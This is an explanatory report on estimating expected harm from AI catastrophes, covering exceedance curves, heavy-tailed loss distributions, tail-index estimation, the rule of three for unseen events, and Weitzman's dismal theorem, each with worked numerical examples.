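# Expected harm from AI catastrophes and its dependence on the tail of the loss distribution

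## Expected harm as the area under an exceedance curve

Expected harm is the average loss from a danger, with each possible loss weighted by its probability. Insurers, dam engineers and regulators of chemical plants use it. People who study catastrophes from artificial intelligence (AI), such as a pandemic designed with a model's help or an attack by AI agents on a power grid, also use it to compare those dangers with others or judge how much prevention is worth. *CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026), which proposes a method for monitoring AI systems in use, defines AI risk as the expected magnitude of harm over a stated time horizon.

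Expected harm is the sum of each scenario's probability times its loss. It also equals the area under the exceedance curve. If X is the harm in a stated period, measured in one unit such as deaths, the exceedance probability P(X > t) is the probability that the harm is greater than t, and the exceedance curve plots this probability against t. Both methods give the same total, but the curve also shows which sizes of loss the total comes from. In estimates for AI, much of the total can come from losses larger than any on record.

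Suppose that in a given year there is a 10% chance of an accident that kills 10 people, a 1% chance of one that kills 1,000 and a 0.01% chance of one that kills 1,000,000, and that at most one can happen. Multiplying each death toll by its probability and adding the results gives an expected harm of 1 + 10 + 100 = 111 deaths.

The same numbers can also be divided by size. All three accidents kill at least 10 people, so the first 10 deaths happen with probability 11.01%. The next 990 happen only in the two larger accidents, and the last 999,000 only in the largest. Each range between two thresholds is called a layer, a term insurers also use for the bands of loss they price separately.

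| Layer (deaths) | Width | Exceedance probability | Expected harm | Expected harm if the largest accident has probability 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | 10 | 11.01% | 1.101 | 1.11 |
| 10 to 1,000 | 990 | 1.01% | 9.999 | 10.89 |
| 1,000 to 1,000,000 | 999,000 | 0.01% | 99.9 | 999 |
| Total | | | 111 | 1,011 |

The last column shows how strongly expected harm depends on the tail, the part of the curve at large thresholds. Raising the annual probability of a million-death accident from 0.01% to 0.1% multiplies expected harm by nine but raises the chance of any deadly accident only from 11.01% to 11.10%. The two cases would be hard to tell apart by observation because, if years are independent, the chance of a century without a million-death accident is 99% at the lower probability and 90% at the higher one.

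Nor is 111 a forecast of a normal year. In 98.99% of years the toll is 10 or zero.

### The formula and its proof

For any harm that cannot be negative,

E[X] = ∫₀^∞ P(X > t) dt

where E[X] is the expected harm. When there are only a few scenarios, the curve is a staircase and the formula amounts to adding up rectangles, as in the table; the University of Cincinnati's *Tail integration add-on from 2019 Notes* calls this case "just a picture". The general proof, which Random's *Expected Value as an Integral*, a chapter of an online probability textbook, also gives, takes two steps.

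The first step rewrites X as an integral. Let 1{X > t} be an indicator, a quantity equal to 1 when the harm is greater than t and 0 otherwise. If 1,000 people die, the indicator is 1 for every threshold from 0 up to 1,000 and 0 from there on, so the area under it is 1,000. The same holds for any other toll, hence

X = ∫₀^∞ 1{X > t} dt.

The second step takes the expectation of both sides and moves it inside the integral. The expectation of an indicator is the probability of the thing it indicates, so

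E[X] = ∫₀^∞ E[1{X > t}] dt = ∫₀^∞ P(X > t) dt.

Tonelli's theorem justifies changing the order of addition. The possible outcomes can be arranged in a table with a row for each way the year could go and a column for each threshold. Adding along the rows first gives the harm in each possible year, which is then averaged. Adding down the columns first gives the exceedance probabilities. The order makes no difference when no entry is negative, because nothing can cancel, but it can matter when some entries are negative. For example, an infinite table could have +1 in every diagonal cell, −1 in the cell just to its right and 0 elsewhere. Every row then adds up to 0, but the first column adds up to 1 and the others to 0, so the total is 0 if the rows are added first and 1 if the columns are. This cannot happen here because harm, as defined in this report, is never negative. The formula also holds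 when expected harm is infinite, since both sides are then infinite.

The formula that equates expected harm with the area under the exceedance curve is usually called the layer cake formula. Suppose each possible year is a column whose height is its death toll and whose width is its probability. The scenario method adds up the areas of these columns. The layer cake formula divides the same total area into horizontal slices. The slice at height t is as wide as the probability that more than t people die in a year, so no slice is wider than the one beneath it. In the example, a column 1,000,000 deaths high and 0.01% of the total width holds 90% of the area. mathlib's *The layer cake formula / Cavalieri's principle / tail probability formula* gives two other names for the result, and the paper *The Darth Vader Rule* gives another.

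### Counting large harms more than proportionally

Some people hold that a million deaths in one disaster are worse than a million deaths spread over many accidents. A function g can express this by assigning a badness g(t) to a toll of t. If g is increasing and smooth and g(0) = 0, then

E[g(X)] = ∫₀^∞ g′(t) P(X > t) dt.

The proof is nearly the same, except that it writes g(X) as the integral of its slope g′ from 0 to X. The indicator again marks the thresholds below X. *Properties of moments of random variables* (Dufour, 1995) proves a more general version, in which g(0) can be nonzero and is added to the integral.

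The slope g′(t) is the weight on one more death when t people have already died. If g(t) = t, every death has weight 1, which gives the plain formula. If g(t) = t², the weight is 2t, so the millionth death counts a thousand times as much as the thousandth, and the largest accident in the example supplies 99.99% of the total, compared with 90% under the plain formula. A function that flattens out, such as g(t) = √t, gives each additional death less weight, and the same accident then supplies about 14%.

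Dutch safety regulation applies a related idea directly to the curve. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a textbook chapter from the Dutch technical university, describes a limit line for industrial sites under which the yearly probability of more than n deaths should stay below 0.001/n². Ten times the deaths must be a hundred times less probable. Engineers call such a line risk averse, and one of the form C/n, with C a constant, risk neutral. A Dutch advisory committee on flood defenses proposed a different device: add three standard deviations to the expected yearly deaths and hold the sum below a limit. A 1% chance of one death and a 0.01% chance of 100 deaths have the same expected harm, 0.01, but standard deviations of about 0.1 and 1. (The textbook's own table has roughly 0.1 for both, from a formula that treats the 100 deaths as independent of each other.)

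Whatever the moral case for such weights, they multiply the part of the curve for which there is the least evidence, so an estimate that uses them depends even more on the tail. It seems best to report the unweighted figure as well.

### Reading the curve on a chart

On a chart with ordinary linear axes, the part of the example's curve that contributes most of the expected harm would be almost invisible. If the horizontal axis covers 0 to 1,000,000 deaths in one meter and the vertical axis covers 0 to 11% in ten centimeters, the first 1,000 deaths take up one millimeter. Beyond that, the curve runs less than a tenth of a millimeter above the axis, but 90% of the area lies under this part of it.

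Engineers therefore use logarithmic scales on both axes, so each factor of ten takes up the same length. When the harm is deaths, they call the result an FN curve. TU Delft's *Risk Curve* traces the most famous one to a petrochemical storage site in Tokyo Bay, whose designers used it to show a regulator how the site's risk compared with that of other engineering works. The logarithmic chart makes the tail visible, but area on the page no longer corresponds to expected harm. London Reconnections' *Transport vs other catastrophic risks* also criticises FN diagrams because the area represents total deaths but the scales make it hard to judge.

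The remedy is a change of variable. A small step dt along the threshold axis equals t times a small step in the logarithm of t, so

E[X] = ∫ t × P(X > t) d(ln t).

On a logarithmic axis, t × P(X > t) measures how much each part of the curve contributes to expected harm. The stretch from 100,000 to 1,000,000 deaths looks as wide as the stretch from 1 to 10, though it spans 100,000 times as many deaths, and multiplying by t corrects for this. In the example, t × P(X > t) is 1.1, 10.1 and 100 just before the successive drops. Although the probabilities fall steeply, each step to the right adds about ten times as much to expected harm as the one before.

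On a chart with two logarithmic axes, all points with the same t × P(X > t) lie on a straight line that drops by a factor of ten for every factor of ten to the right. The risk-neutral limit line has this slope. Larger harms contribute more to the expected value than smaller ones where the exceedance curve falls more gently than this, and less where it falls more steeply. A curve that follows C/t exactly adds 2.3 × C to the expected value for every factor of ten in t, so the total grows without limit unless something caps the harm. Power-law tails raise this problem in general.

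*A Remark on the Alternative Expectation Formula* (Hong, 2012) shows that if expected harm is finite, the product of a harm level t and the probability of exceeding it, t × P(X > t), approaches zero as t grows. This is because the product is at most the part of the expected harm that comes from outcomes above t, and that part shrinks to zero when the total is finite.

### Bounding the area from a few points

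Nobody has the whole exceedance curve for AI, but an analyst may have a probability at one threshold from a survey and at another from a model. Because the curve never rises, two such points limit the area between them. Between thresholds a and b, the curve is at most P(X > a) and at least P(X > b), so the layer's expected harm lies between (b − a) × P(X > b) and (b − a) × P(X > a).

Suppose an analyst knows only three facts about the example: P(X > 100) is 1.01%, P(X > 100,000) is 0.01%, and the death toll cannot exceed a cap of 1,000,000.

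| Layer (deaths) | Least possible | Most possible | Actual value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 100 | 1.01 | 100 | 2.01 |
| 100 to 100,000 | 9.99 | 1,008.99 | 18.99 |
| 100,000 to 1,000,000 | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| Total | 11 | 1,198.99 | 111 |

The range is wide but still useful, and a well-placed third point narrows it. If the analyst learns that P(X > 1,000) is also 0.01%, the curve must be flat from 1,000 to 100,000, and the greatest possible total falls from about 1,199 to about 209.

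Adding points in the middle of the curve does not narrow the range in the last row. With the known probabilities fixed, the upper bound above the highest known threshold depends only on the cap. Raising the cap from 1,000,000 to a world population of 8 billion raises the last layer's maximum from 90 expected deaths to 799,990. To get a single figure instead of a range, the analyst has to make a tail assumption, which specifies the shape of the curve above that threshold.

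Without a cap on the possible harm, a single point on the exceedance curve sets no upper bound on the expected harm. Dufour proves that, for any threshold and any probability below 1 that the harm stays at or below it, the expected harm can be any number above the threshold. A trustworthy finding that an AI system has a 99.9% chance of causing no more than 100 deaths is therefore mathematically compatible with an expected harm of 200 deaths or 200 million. A single point does give a lower bound, because Markov's inequality implies that the expected harm is at least t × P(X > t), whatever the rest of the curve looks like.

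One option is to make no assumption about the tail. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, does this for measures of extreme loss. Where no defensible loss distribution exists, the evaluator reports bounds and the results of severe but plausible scenarios instead of inventing a tail figure. This is sensible for an organization asking whether it could survive a bad failure. It is less helpful to a government choosing between two precautions on a fixed budget, because the choice will imply some view of the tail even if nobody writes it down.

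### One event or a whole year

People who model hurricanes and earthquakes for insurers distinguish two exceedance curves. The occurrence curve gives the probability that the loss from the year's largest single event exceeds a threshold, and the aggregate curve gives the probability that the year's total loss does. Confusing the two curves gives the wrong area.

*Notes on Using Property Catastrophe Model Results* (Homer and Li, 2017) gives an example with four simulated years. One event costs 100 in year 1, nothing happens in year 2, two events cost 500 and 300 in year 3, and one event costs 100 in year 4. The yearly totals are 100, 0, 800 and 100, and their average, 250, is the area under the aggregate curve. The area under the occurrence curve is 175, because that curve counts only the largest event in each year and so leaves out the event of 300. The two curves are identical if two or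 more events can never happen in the same year, and nearly identical if the chance of that is very small.

A third kind of curve, common in engineering, plots how many events per year exceed each threshold. The area under it is again the expected yearly total. In the same four years, one event a year exceeds any threshold below 100, half an event a year exceeds any threshold from 100 to 300, and a quarter of an event a year exceeds any threshold from 300 to 500, so the area is 100 + 100 + 50 = 250. The frequency and the probability are almost equal for rare events but differ for common ones. The documentation of aggregate, an insurance-modeling package, gives the example of events that strike at random twelve times a year on average. The chance of a year without any is about 6 in a million, so the yearly probability of at least one is just under 1, while the frequency is 12.

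With AI, it may be unclear what counts as one event. Suppose a medical model with a hidden flaw causes one death in each of 3,000 hospitals in a year. The largest loss on the occurrence curve is one death if each death counts as an event, but 3,000 if the flaw does. The yearly total is 3,000 either way, so this report uses X for the total harm in the period.

### Unit, period, cause and baseline

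An expected harm means little until its author has defined what X measures, starting with the unit. *CENTRY* assumes a loss function that turns every outcome into one non-negative number, and building that function is most of the work. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which collected the judgments of 272 experts, used a severity scale that mixes units. It defined catastrophic harm as, for example, more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilization. If these thresholds are read as an exchange rate, one death equals $100,000. The upper limits of the lower category "substantial", 99 casualties or $100 million, imply about $1 million per casualty. The scale can sort risks into rough classes, but it can't serve as the horizontal axis of an exceedance curve, because the same point on it stands for different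 amounts of harm depending on which unit an expert had in mind.

The period matters because probabilities and expected totals grow at different rates as the period lengthens. If the yearly chances in the example hold for ten independent years, expected deaths rise tenfold, from 111 to 1,110, while the chance of at least one 10-death accident rises from 10% to 65%. Plotting a probability "by 2100" and a probability "per year" on the same curve therefore requires converting one into the other.

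An estimate of harm also depends on which deaths it attributes to AI. AI might be the only cause of a death, one of several causes, or present without contributing. *R-BED* separates the decisions that an AI system's output influenced from those that a failure affected, and both from the decisions where harm occurred. It also warns against using everything an activity puts at risk as an estimate of loss. The expert study drew a similar line for misuse, and counted under weapons and cyberattacks any harm that requires a person to use AI as a weapon. Estimates based on the same facts can differ by a large factor if they draw this line in different places.

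The baseline is the world to which one compares. If self-driving cars kill 100 people in a year in which human drivers would have killed 150, the harm from the cars is 100 deaths when one counts every death they cause, and −50 when one counts the difference they make. *R-BED* uses the difference, its "incremental loss", and notes that it can be negative. The plain area formula then no longer applies. Dufour gives the replacement, which subtracts a second area for the outcomes below zero:

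E[X] = ∫₀^∞ P(X > t) dt − ∫₀^∞ P(X < −t) dt.

The first integral alone gives the expected harm from the bad outcomes and leaves out the lives saved in the good ones. Catastrophe planners can legitimately use it, but it does not measure the net effect of AI.

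## What probability theory says about heavy tails

Two assumptions about the tail can agree on the probability of a smaller harm but give very different probabilities for extreme harms. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. If the tail is exponential and these events kill 2,000 people on average, the yearly probability of an event that kills more than 100,000 is about 10⁻⁴⁵. If the probability of exceeding a death toll is instead inversely proportional to that toll, the yearly probability is 1 in 10,000.

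A tail is heavy if it falls more slowly than any exponential. The most common model of a heavy tail is the power law, in which the probability P(X > t) that a loss X exceeds t falls as t^−α. The exponent α is called the tail index. A loss that exceeds some threshold has a 10^−α chance of also exceeding ten times that threshold, whatever the threshold is. That chance is about 1 in 32 if α = 1.5, 1 in 10 if α = 1 and nearly 1 in 3 if α = 0.5.

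Real tails follow a power law only roughly, so *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) allows an extra factor L(t) that changes so slowly that L(ct)/L(t) approaches 1 as t grows, for any fixed c, as a logarithm does. The lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the harm follows a bell curve, has a heavy tail that is not a power law, and its mean is always finite. *How Much Data Do You Need?* (Taleb, 2018) shows that the lognormal behaves like a bell curve when its spread is small and much like a power law when its spread is large.

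### The same event under three tail indices

Take the 1% yearly chance of at least 1,000 deaths, add a power-law tail above that, and set a cap of 8 billion deaths, roughly everyone alive. With p = 0.01, u = 1,000 and M = 8 billion,

P(X > t) = p × (t/u)^−α for t between u and M, and 0 from M upward.

Leaving out accidents with fewer than 1,000 deaths, the curve is flat at 1% from 0 to 1,000, and this layer contributes p × u = 10 deaths a year. For the rest, measure harm in multiples of u by writing s = t/u, and let R = M/u = 8,000,000. The area above u is then p × u times the integral of s^−α from 1 to R. Adding the first layer gives

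E[X] = p × u × [1 + (R^(1−α) − 1)/(1 − α)] if α is not 1, and

E[X] = p × u × (1 + ln R) if α = 1.

The table divides the result into tenfold layers.

| Layer (deaths) | α = 1.5 | α = 1 | α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,000 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 13.7 | 23.0 | 43 |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 4.3 | 23.0 | 137 |
| 100,000 to 1 million | 1.4 | 23.0 | 432 |
| 1 million to 10 million | 0.4 | 23.0 | 1,368 |
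| 10 million to 100 million | 0.1 | 23.0 | 4,325 |
| 100 million to 1 billion | 0.04 | 23.0 | 13,675 |
| 1 billion to 8 billion | 0.01 | 20.8 | 36,569 |
| Expected deaths a year | 30 | 169 | 56,559 |

The contribution to expected harm changes by a factor of 10^(1−α) from one full tenfold layer to the next. It shrinks by about two thirds if α = 1.5, stays level if α = 1 and roughly triples if α = 0.5. The part of the curve up to 100,000 deaths therefore accounts for 93% of expected harm if α = 1.5, but only 0.3% if α = 0.5.

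### Infinite expected harm

Without a cap, R grows without limit. If α is greater than 1, R^(1−α) shrinks to zero and expected harm settles at p × u × α/(α − 1), which is 30 deaths a year for α = 1.5. If α = 1, the term ln R grows forever, and if α is below 1, so does R^(1−α). Expected harm is then infinite. Hong's result gives a shorter proof, because t × P(X > t) does not approach zero in this example: it stays at 10 when α = 1 and grows when α is smaller. (Exactly at α = 1, an extra factor L(t) that falls like 1/(ln t)² would make the total finite again.)

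The average harm among large events is also finite only when the tail index α is greater than 1. *Pareto models for risk management* (Charpentier and Flachaire, 2019) gives this average as αt/(α − 1) for events above a threshold t. With α = 1.5, events above 1,000 deaths average 3,000 deaths, and events above a million average 3 million. With α = 1.1, the average is eleven times the threshold, and the multiple grows without limit as α falls toward 1.

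Expected harm can be infinite even though every event does finite harm. In that case, the average annual toll does not converge as more years are included. Such distributions can arise from ordinary quantities, as in Chen and Wang's example of 1/U, where U is a number picked at random between 0 and 1. This exceeds t whenever U is below 1/t, so its exceedance probability is 1/t, a power law with α = 1. Harm inversely proportional to a safety margin would have this tail if the margin were equally likely to take any value down to zero.

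Published estimates of α are often close to 1 or below it. Chen and Wang's review lists values of 0.6 to 1.5 for earthquake losses, about 0.85 for the cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta, and 0.6 to 0.7 for cyber losses. It also lists fits to wars and epidemics, which the section on past losses examines. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) surveys similar examples and notes that infinite-mean models fit them better overall, although no one can be sure a real dataset came from one. Infinite expectations also arise in economics, most famously in Martin Weitzman's theorem on climate damage, which is discussed with cost-benefit models.

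### What a cap changes

Since the number of people alive is finite, the expected number of deaths is finite for any α. But when α is small, it depends heavily on the cap. Someone who believes that no AI accident could kill more than 1% of humanity might lower the cap to 80 million. The expected total then stays at 30 deaths a year for α = 1.5, but falls from 169 to 123 for α = 1 and from about 56,600 to about 5,600 for α = 0.5. Someone who also counts people who would otherwise have been born might raise the cap to 800 billion, which gives totals of 30, 215 and about 566,000 for the same values of α. Chen and Wang warn that bounding an infinite-mean model, or giving it a lighter tail, can produce "varying or even misleading results".

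The probability of reaching the cap matters as much as its position. In the example, the curve's height at 8 billion is the yearly probability that everyone dies, which is about 1 in 283,000 for α = 0.5. Multiplied by 8 billion, that comes to 28,284 expected deaths a year, half of the total. Choosing this index and this cap therefore also means forecasting the probability of human extinction, using a curve that starts at an accident eight million times smaller.

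Another way to impose the cap is to rule out outcomes above 8 billion deaths, instead of counting them as the death of everyone, and spread their probability proportionally over smaller events. The total for α = 0.5 then drops to 28,284 deaths a year, while the total for α = 1 drops only from 169 to 159. A record of smaller accidents gives no reason to prefer either treatment. It seems better to estimate the probability of extinction separately, from any relevant evidence, and add its contribution explicitly. Each one-in-a-million yearly chance of 8 billion deaths adds 8,000 deaths a year, which is 47 times the total of 169 for α = 1.

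### Estimating the tail index

The usual way to estimate α is the Hill estimator. If losses X above a threshold u follow a power law, ln(X/u) exceeds s with probability e^−αs, so it is exponentially distributed with mean 1/α. The estimator averages ln(X/u) over the k events above u and takes the reciprocal. Suppose five accidents killed 1,200, 1,500, 2,000, 4,000 and 12,000 people. With u = 1,000, the average logarithm is 1.03 and the estimate of α is 0.97. If the worst accident had killed 120,000 people, the average death toll would be 25,740 instead of 4,140, but the estimate of α would fall only to 0.67, because logarithms dampen the effect of a single extreme value.

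For large samples, Charpentier and Flachaire give the standard error of the estimated tail index α as about α/√k, where k is the number of large events used in the estimate. With 25 large events and an estimate of 1, the standard error is 0.2 and the 95% range is about 0.6 to 1.4. In the example, expected harm is about 14,400 deaths a year if the index is 0.6 and about 35 if it is 1.4, a difference of a factor of about 400.

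At a rate of 1% a year, collecting 25 events would take about 2,500 years, so in practice an analyst would have to lower the threshold or include events from other kinds of disaster. Narrowing the range to between 0.9 and 1.1 would take about 384 events, and expected harm would still be about 400 deaths a year at 0.9 and 90 at 1.1.

When the index α is uncertain, expected harm is the average of the totals for its possible values, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose an analyst considers α values of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 equally likely. The three totals average about 18,900 deaths a year, and nearly all of that comes from the possibility that α is 0.5. The formula gives 169 deaths a year for the average index of 1. A report that gives only the total for the best estimate of α therefore understates expected harm, often by a large factor.

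Errors in α matter more the further into the tail one extrapolates. Gösgens, van Parys and Zwart (2026) point out in *Large and Moderate Deviations for Conservative Tail-Index Estimation* that overestimating α as (1 + θ)α makes the estimated probability of an event of size x too low by a factor of x^(θα). If α is 1 and the estimate is 1.2, the estimated probability is too low by a factor of 2.5 for an event 100 times the threshold, and by a factor of 16 for an event a million times the threshold.

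Overestimating α understates the risk of extreme events, so a dike designed with too high an α may fail. Gösgens and colleagues therefore propose multiplying the Hill estimate by 1 − θ, which makes the chance of overestimating α fall exponentially as k grows. They prove that no estimator that uses the same k largest values and is unaffected by the unit of measurement can match this protection with less bias. This caution is better suited to designing a dike than to comparing expected harms. Lowering an estimate of α from 1 to 0.8 would raise the figure in the example from 169 to about 1,160 deaths a year, and readers should know how much of that figure is a safety margin.

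The standard error also leaves out any error from choosing the wrong threshold. If the curve becomes a power law only at very large sizes, events just above a low threshold bias the estimate, and adding more of them shrinks the standard error without removing the bias. Analysts therefore plot the estimate against the number of events included and look for a range where it is stable. In Chen and Wang's plot for the Alberta wildfires, the estimate levels off near 0.85 when about the largest 5% of costs are included. Some plots never level off. Charpentier and Flachaire call the Hill estimator "dangerous to use" on tails that are only approximately power laws, and report that specialists call the worst cases "Hill horror plots".

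### Peaks over threshold

A more flexible method, peaks over threshold, fits a curve to the amounts by which harms exceed a threshold. If an event passes u, its excess is y = X − u, and the usual model for the excess is the generalized Pareto distribution:

P(X − u > y | X > u) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

Here σ sets the scale and ξ the shape. A positive ξ gives a heavy, power-law tail with index α = 1/ξ. As ξ approaches 0, the formula becomes an exponential, which has a light tail. A negative ξ gives a tail that ends at a finite maximum. The data help determine which case applies.

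A theorem that Guus Balkema and Laurens de Haan published in 1974, and James Pickands in 1975, supports using this distribution. For a wide class of distributions, the distribution of the excess approaches a generalized Pareto distribution as the threshold rises. Like the central limit theorem for averages, this theorem makes one family of curves a reasonable choice for extremes even when nobody knows the original distribution.

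Under the fitted curve, the layers above u contribute P(X > u) × σ/(1 − ξ) to expected harm if ξ is below 1. If ξ is 1 or more and there is no cap, they contribute an infinite amount. The power law with α = 1.5 corresponds to ξ = 2/3 and σ = 667, which gives 0.01 × 667/(1/3) = 20 deaths a year. Adding the 10 from the bottom layer gives 30, as before.

The theorem concerns a limit and does not determine how high the threshold must be for a given set of data. Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026), who use the method in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* to train a neural network to hedge financial risks, explain that a higher threshold makes the generalized Pareto curve a better approximation but leaves fewer events with which to estimate it. They add that the curve may be wrong even if a statistical test does not reject it. Other researchers have applied extreme-value methods to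 the outputs of AI models, where they can generate far more observations than any disaster record contains.

### Why the average of past losses is usually too low

The average of the harms on record usually underestimates expected harm when the tail is heavy. If expected harm is finite, the mean of this average over all the records that could have occurred equals the true value, but only because a few of those records have averages far above it.

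In the example with α = 1.5, events that kill at least 1,000 people kill 3,000 on average, but 81% of them kill fewer than that. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) reports that 92% of observations fall below the mean for the power law behind the popular 80/20 rule. With a heavier tail, the average in the historical record can be far below the true average. If α = 0.5 and a 1,000-year record contains the expected ten events, there is a 50% chance that none of them killed more than 223,000 people. In that case, the recorded average is at most 2,230 deaths a year, while the true average is 56,559.

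In *Yep, We're Skewed*, an article for insurance actuaries, Fleming (2008) simulated lognormal losses whose standard deviation was ten times their mean. The most likely sample average was 85% of the true mean with 500 losses and 96% with 10,000. Averages can converge much more slowly under power laws. Taleb calculates that an average of 543 observations from a power law with α = 3 is as stable as an average of 30 from a bell curve. With α of about 1.14, matching that stability takes more than a billion additional observations.

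In the rare cases when the average of n observations exceeds the true mean by a sizeable amount d, the usual cause is one observation larger than n × d. The probability of this is therefore about n × P(X > nd). Van Parys and Zwart (2025) describe this for revenues in *Robust Mean Estimation for Optimization*, and the same mathematics applies to harms. An average of past disasters will tend to stay too low for a long time and then jump too high after the first very large one. Fleming sees a similar pattern in insurance prices, which drift below expected losses in quiet years and overshoot after a catastrophe.

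Heavy tails make estimates of rare-event probabilities less accurate, as they do estimates of averages. In the simulations of *Propagation of Input Tail Uncertainty in Rare-Event Estimation* (2024), estimates based on the same amount of data were more likely to be too low for heavy tails than for light ones. One partial remedy is to estimate the tail index first and then compute the mean from the fitted curve. The result, sometimes called the shadow mean, is best known for its use with records of wars and epidemics.

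### Events that have never happened

With no events on record, there is no data to average or fit, but the event-free years still limit how high the yearly probability is likely to be. If that probability is q, the chance of n independent years without an event is (1 − q)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for q gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This upper 95% confidence bound is called the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it for n above 30 to surgeons who reported operations without a death. According to the review *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators also use the rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial, but it can make an unseen side effect look more frequent than it is.

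For a new technology the bound is loose. Ten years without a particular kind of AI disaster excludes, at the 95% level, only yearly probabilities above about 26% (for so few years the exact formula is more accurate than 3/n). Lowering the bound to the 1% in the example takes about 300 years without an event.

Using the bound as an estimate can also lead to serious mistakes. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, consider a new contrast agent for X-rays that caused no serious reaction in 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%, though the old agent's known rate was 0.15%. A Bayesian analysis combines the data with a prior, a distribution that expresses what one believed beforehand. When no events have been observed, the estimate depends heavily on the prior. Winkler and colleagues use a prior centered on the old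 agent's rate and estimate 0.022%. A prior that treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely gives about 0.6%.

Winkler and colleagues also show that a seemingly cautious high bound can make a danger look less likely. One of them had a newborn daughter who tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder in a screening program that had produced about 13,000 correct negatives and no false positives. Using the rule-of-three bound as the false-positive rate gave a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder, while using their own best estimate of that rate gave 5.3%. They recommend using the whole distribution of plausible probabilities, which for expected harm means averaging over it, as with the three values of α above.

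Even a very long record without a catastrophe can be consistent with large expected harm. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) conclude in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* that the yearly probability of extinction from natural causes is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000. They base this bound on the 200,000 years or more that *Homo sapiens* has survived, and use a much stricter criterion than 95% confidence. For a population of 8 billion, a probability at that bound would mean about 571,000 expected deaths a year.

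### When extrapolation is justified

Extrapolating from moderate harms to extreme ones makes sense if the events come from one process that stays the same over the record and the forecast period. The events should also be close to independent. A thousand incidents that all stem from one flaw in a widely used AI model are closer to one observation than to a thousand, so the formula α/√k would greatly understate the uncertainty in the estimate of α. The threshold must be high enough that losses above it closely follow the tail's limiting shape, with enough events above it to estimate that shape. Finally, whatever turns small events into large ones must work the same way up to the sizes of interest.

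Nobody can verify this last condition from the recorded harms alone. Gösgens and colleagues show why by taking any curve, keeping it unchanged up to a point that the data will probably never reach, and attaching a different power law beyond it. In the running example, if the tail follows α = 1.5 up to 100,000 deaths and α = 0.5 after that, the expected harm is about 592 deaths a year instead of 30. But with 25 events of at least 1,000 deaths, there is a 97.5% chance that none passes 100,000, and the record then contains no sign of the change. Gösgens and colleagues conclude that the only estimators with a uniform guarantee against overestimating α are useless, because they tend to zero whatever the data.

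The case for a tail assumption therefore has to rest partly on knowledge of the mechanism. An epidemic spreads from person to person in much the same way at 1,000 cases as at 100,000, which is some reason to use one curve for both sizes. *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) proposes a theoretical mechanism for AI. A system does no harm while some parameter, such as its computing resources or the intensity of attacks on it, stays below a critical value, and the harm jumps once the parameter crosses that value. Perrier argues that the harm can then have a power-law tail. But if the harm grows as a power of the distance past the critical value, it has such a tail only if the parameter's distribution has one. Perrier has no data on how the harm grows or how the parameter is distributed, so the model shows how a heavy tail could arise but doesn't supply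 a value for α.

A change in the process can invalidate an extrapolation even if the old fit was good. Suppose that all events used to come from a source with α = 1.5, and that one in a thousand now comes from a new source with α = 0.5. The yearly chance of an event is still 1%, but the expected harm rises from 30 to about 87 deaths a year, and the new source would take 100,000 years on average to produce its first event. Charpentier and Flachaire note that when independent power-law harms add up, the total has the smaller of their indices. A new source can therefore determine the far tail even if it accounts for almost none of the recorded harm.

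Snyder-Beattie and colleagues restrict their extinction bound for the same reason. It covers only natural risks that have stayed constant or declined, and they say that no similar guarantee exists for dangers that earlier humans did not face. AI systems change much faster than the hazards in their study. A new model may have abilities that no model in the incident record had, while better safeguards may prevent failures that were once common. Either change can alter the frequency of events, the tail index or both, so older data make a fit more precise only to the extent that the old systems resemble the new ones.

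## Cost-benefit models of catastrophe

Economists who compare the cost of preventing a catastrophe with the benefit need to estimate expected harm, which requires an assumption about the tail of the loss distribution. The best-known warning about this assumption comes from climate economics. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) proved a "dismal theorem", which states that the expected benefit of protecting the future can be infinite when people are unsure how widely outcomes can vary. Later models of AI risk avoid this infinity by treating human extinction as a finite loss, so their results depend on the size of that loss and on how much a given amount of spending reduces the risk.

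### The dismal theorem step by step

Weitzman measures harm in lost consumption. The model has two dates, the present and about two centuries from now. Present consumption is 1, and future consumption, after all climate damage, is C. Its logarithm, Y = ln C, is 0 if consumption doesn't change and −4.6 if it falls by 99%. An extra unit of consumption is worth C^−η, where η measures aversion to risk. If η = 2, an extra dollar is worth four times as much to people who consume half as much.

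Apart from a discount for time, people should give up E[C^−η] units today for one guaranteed extra unit in the future. This expectation equals E[e^−ηY], which is infinite by the theorem.

The usual starting point is a bell curve for Y with a known mean μ and a known standard deviation s. The expectation is then finite:

E[e^−ηY] = e^(−ημ + η²s²/2).

But it rises very fast with s. With η = 2 and μ = 0, it is 7.4 for s = 1, about 3,000 for s = 2 and about 66 million for s = 3.

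The first important assumption is that nobody knows s. People have n observations of Y and a prior for s proportional to s^−k, which has the same form in any unit of measurement. For large s, the probability of the observations falls as s^−n, so after seeing the data, people give large values of s a weight that falls only as s^−(n+k).

The next step averages over s. A mixture of narrow and wide bell curves has fatter tails than any one of them, and here the result is a Student-t distribution, whose density falls as |y|^−(n+k). This fat tail comes from the slowly falling prior. More data make the tail thinner, but no finite amount makes it as thin as a bell curve's.

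The infinity comes from the last step, which converts consumption into value, and it arises even if the tail of Y is not especially heavy. With 50 observations and k = 1, the tail index n + k − 1 is 50, and the expected value of Y is finite. But as Y falls, e^−ηY grows exponentially while the density shrinks only as a power, so their product grows without limit. The conversion assumes that consumption can fall arbitrarily close to zero and that the value of an extra unit grows without limit as it does. If η is above 1, utility also falls without limit, and expected utility is minus infinity.

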